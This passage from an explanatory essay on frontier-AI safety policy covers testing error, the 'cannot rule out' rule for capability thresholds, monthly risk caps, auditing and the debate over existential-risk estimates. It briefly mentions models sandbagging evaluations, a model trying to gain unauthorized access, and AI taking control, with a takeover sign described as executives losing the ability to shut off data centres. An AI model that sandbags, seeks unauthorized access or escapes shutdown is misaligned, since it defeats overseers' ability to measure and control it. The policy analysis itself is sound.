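| Source of error | Usual effect on the reading | Does repeating the same test help? | Better remedy |
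|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Too high or too low | Yes, if the tasks are new | More independent tasks |
| Tests that are too easy | Too low for the best models | No | Harder tasks |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | No | Better tools, expert users, more attempts |
| Sandbagging | Too low | No | Fine-tuning and inspection of the training process |

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model has to find a weakness in computer code. If the solution was in its training data, the model may simply remember it, so passing the test wouldn't show that it can find new weaknesses. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking up a solution, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

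### The "cannot rule out" rule

A developer can compare the threshold with the upper end of the plausible range instead of the central estimate. The developer must then add safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes both comparisons and recommends more testing if the confidence interval includes the threshold.

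Anthropic applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did the same in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution, as having reached the High level for cybersecurity.

The most consequential case so far is GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

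If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would have spent 25 more days working on a Critical model under weaker controls. The alarm was correct, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the rule produces false alarms. Outsiders may never learn that rate, because a developer that has already added the safeguards has less reason to keep testing whether they were necessary.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the rule for handling uncertainty. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

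The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around risk reports and a safety roadmap, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause then depends on the competitor's progress as well as the test result, which raises the problems of races described earlier.

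### What the rule costs as tests get noisier

The two-state model can show the price of this caution. Let a reading of 1 be the average for a model exactly at the threshold, and 0 the average for a safe model. Suppose the developer adds safeguards unless it can be 95 percent confident that the model is below the threshold. The cutoff on the reading is then

1 − 1.645σ

This keeps the miss rate at 5 percent at every noise level. The false-alarm rate is Φ(1.645 − 1/σ), which rises quickly with σ. The table compares the rule with a fixed safety margin of 0.5 below the threshold. As before, 10 percent of models are dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

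| σ | False alarms, "cannot rule out" | Average loss, "cannot rule out" | False alarms and misses, fixed margin | Average loss, fixed margin | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.51 | 2% each | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.83 | 16% each | 1.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 74% | 1.17 | 31% each | 3.36 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.29 | 40% each | 4.37 | 0.90 |

With a precise test, the fixed margin is slightly more cautious and does better. With noisier tests, the "cannot rule out" rule does much better because its margin grows with the noise. But the rule's 95 percent confidence level is a convention that ignores the base rate and the losses. Once σ passes about 0.56, the rule does worse than adding safeguards to every model, which has an average loss of 0.90.

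Under the same calculation, if every estimate is as noisy as the one for Mythos Preview, the hypothetical 24-hour threshold requires safeguards whenever the estimated horizon is above a cutoff of 11 hours. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours, half the threshold, would trigger them 58 percent of the time. If METR halved the noise, the cutoff would rise to about 16 hours and the same model would trigger the safeguards 10 percent of the time.

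This gives a developer a good reason to pay for better tests, because more precise estimates mean fewer unnecessary safeguards. Under a rule that uses the central estimate, noise helps a developer whose model is over the threshold, because it makes the model more likely to pass.

### Safety margins

The confidence interval usually covers only sampling noise. If weak elicitation or sandbagging lowers all of a dangerous model's readings by 0.3, the miss rate of the "cannot rule out" rule rises from 5 to 33 percent at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1, where the cutoff is much lower, it rises only to 9 percent. Under this rule, a precise test can therefore miss dangerous models more often than a noisy test with the same bias.

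A fixed margin can protect against such a bias. Adding a further margin of 0.3 returns the miss rate at σ = 0.25 to 5 percent, but raises the false-alarm rate for safe models with unbiased readings from 1 to 12 percent. A sensible cutoff is therefore the threshold minus two margins, one for random noise, which shrinks with more testing, and a fixed one for the largest plausible bias.

Raman and colleagues recommend large margins. If a developer's threshold for weapons-related knowledge is the level of a human expert, they suggest lowering it to about half that level, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights. Users can also remove the safeguards by training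 the model further, so Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should be based only on what the model can do without safeguards.

A margin must also allow for progress between tests. If a developer's models double their time horizon every four months and the developer tests them every two months, the horizon can grow by 41 percent before the next test. To keep it below 24 hours throughout, the developer has to act once the true horizon reaches 17 hours, before allowing for measurement error.

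### A cap on monthly risk

Capability thresholds can require the same precautions from a careful developer and a reckless one if their models are equally capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes several ways for the US government to slow AI development, including a cap on the risk itself, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk over a future period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap.

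The 1 percent figure comes from a rough calculation by the AI Futures Project. In its example, going from an AI that can fully automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans. With risk caps, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. Dividing the risk among three companies gives roughly 1 percent a month for each.

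However, the combined risk also depends on the length of the period. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month have a combined risk of 42 percent over 18 months, but 60 percent over 30 months. If the caps slow development by a year, each company can average only about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

All of these figures are extremely high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares its cap of one percent a month with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The cap is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The project defends the cap only as what might be achievable while a rival keeps developing AI.

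The advantage of capping risk is that a company can comply by becoming safer as well as by slowing down. It could choose a less efficient design that is easier to inspect, or withdraw a model that it found trying to gain unauthorized access. Neither step would help it comply with a limit on compute.

The main difficulty is that the cap applies to the noisiest of the three quantities. Suppose the assessors' average is within a factor of 3 of the true risk about two thirds of the time. A company with a true risk of 2 percent, twice the cap, would then pass 26 percent of its assessments, and one with a true risk of 0.5 percent would fail 26 percent. If that factor were 10, both figures would be 38 percent.

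The method of averaging also matters. If four assessors put the risk at 0.1 percent and a fifth puts it at 6 percent, the simple average is 1.3 percent and the company fails because of one assessor, whereas with the median, 0.1 percent, it would pass easily. The simple average is reasonable if each assessor is equally likely to be right, but it gives the company a strong incentive to remove the most pessimistic one.

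The AI Futures Project acknowledges several weaknesses.

- The assessors have to be competent and accurate, and the government has to give their estimates real weight.
- Companies will press them for lower estimates, and an institution that resists such pressure is hard to build.
- A government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder to do with a limit on compute that applies equally to all.
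- A monthly cap rewards lower risk in the near term, but may not encourage safety research that takes years to pay off.
- The assessors would need to agree on what counts as a takeover. An early sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, leaves time to act but is harder to define than a later one, such as a billion deaths.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose ways to make outside assessors more independent, including standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now assessors would have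 to rely partly on information that companies could distort.

### Can a risk ceiling and a deadline both hold?

Gan asks whether a company could stay below a monthly risk ceiling even if assessors measured risk perfectly. As described earlier, any policy in this model needs safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. A policy may still fail above that minimum, because the 57 percent figure was calculated with all compute going to safety research for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building better models.

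Gan therefore also looks for a policy that works. In his model, the danger at any moment has two parts. One comes from operating the current model and continues during a pause. The other comes from moving to a stronger model and stops when development stops. If h is the first part and k is the added danger per unit of progress, the rate of catastrophe is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger of the current model and all later ones.

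The policy is to learn first and develop later.

1. For 12 months, the company devotes all its compute to safety research and makes no progress in capability.
2. Its total compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent.
3. It spends the rest on safety research until development ends at month 30, exactly a year late.

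This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether some other policy could keep both promises. At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years.

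The result depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than assumed. Postponing some research until better models are available might then help, but would leave earlier models less protected.

This model can also include measurement errors. If assessors might underestimate the risk by a factor of 2, a regulator can compensate by halving the ceiling. The company must then halve the danger once more, which takes at least 2.9 months of full-time safety research at the assumed productivity. Protecting against a tenfold underestimate adds almost 10 months, which raises the minimum from 17 to 27 of the 30 months available. A regulator with a deadline therefore has time to allow for moderate errors but not for very large ones.

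Old assessments cause errors too. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the danger passes the ceiling after about 13 months, then grows roughly 24-fold over the last five months at an accelerating rate. It more than triples in the final month, so by the end a month-old assessment could understate the current danger by about 70 percent.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such estimates at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with accidents, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics and the record of smaller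 impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ enormously.

Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

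A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet with a standard scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. That method also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

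Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's intuition doesn't count as one. They prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

Law professor Tokson (2024) points out in his reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, that governments already regulate dangers they cannot quantify precisely, such as pandemics and genetic modification. When a technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He also thinks the risk can be estimated in parts: the probability that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that this leads to extinction. Each part has some precedent, such as programs that achieved their stated goal in a harmful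 way and species that died out after a more capable one arrived.

Breaking the risk into parts makes the reasoning easier to check but doesn't make the estimate precise. If the three probabilities are 50, 20 and 10 percent, their product is 1 percent. If each could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, the product could be anywhere from 0.125 to 8 percent. As described earlier, Tokson's worst-case rule can justify almost any restriction unless the restriction's own worst case also counts. He accepts, though, that regulation would be unjustified if its likely harm, including lost benefits, were greater than the harm it prevented.

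A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a similar objection to their position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose a precaution would eliminate the risk and costs one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe. It is worthwhile at either group's median estimate, 0.38 percent or 3 percent, so nobody has to decide which group is right. If it costs 1 percent of that loss, it is worthwhile at 3 percent but not at 0.38 percent. A cap of 1 percent a month can run into the same problem because the assessors' estimates could easily fall on both sides of it.

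### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish direct and indirect uses of a risk threshold. A company uses the threshold directly when it estimates a model's risk and compares the estimate with the threshold. It uses the threshold indirectly when it works out in advance which capabilities would make the risk unacceptable, then tests for those. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and use risk estimates to help set them.

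Suppose a government will accept up to $1 billion a year in additional expected damage from cyberattacks. Criminals make 100 serious attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success causes $500 million in damage. An AI model that raised the success rate to 3 percent would cause two more successful attacks a year, adding the full $1 billion in damage. The capability threshold is therefore a success rate of 3 percent, which testers can test for by giving the model to skilled people in a controlled experiment.

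The risk estimate is still uncertain. The threshold should be about 1.7 percent if there were 300 attempts a year instead of 100, and 7.7 percent if there were 30. But experts can argue about this number before a particular model and its release date are at stake. Once they have settled it, they only need to determine what the model can do. Gekker and colleagues favour capability thresholds for the same reason, since disputes over a test's design do less damage than disputes over its result.

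*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this approach to several dangers and shows that the evidence is uneven. For cyberattacks, it derives a minimum threshold from expected harm, although important numbers remain uncertain. For biological weapons, a main missing input is an estimate of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. For AI that automates AI research, it uses an increase in the rate of AI progress as the threshold instead of an estimate of harm.

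This approach meets some of the objections from both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on particular tests, because they can be checked against results. The AI Futures Project regards limits based on capability or compute as cruder than a risk cap but easier to verify. But a capability threshold can go out of date without anyone noticing, for example if the number of attackers triples while the model's test results stay the same. The risk estimate behind it therefore needs regular review, even when no new model is close to the threshold.
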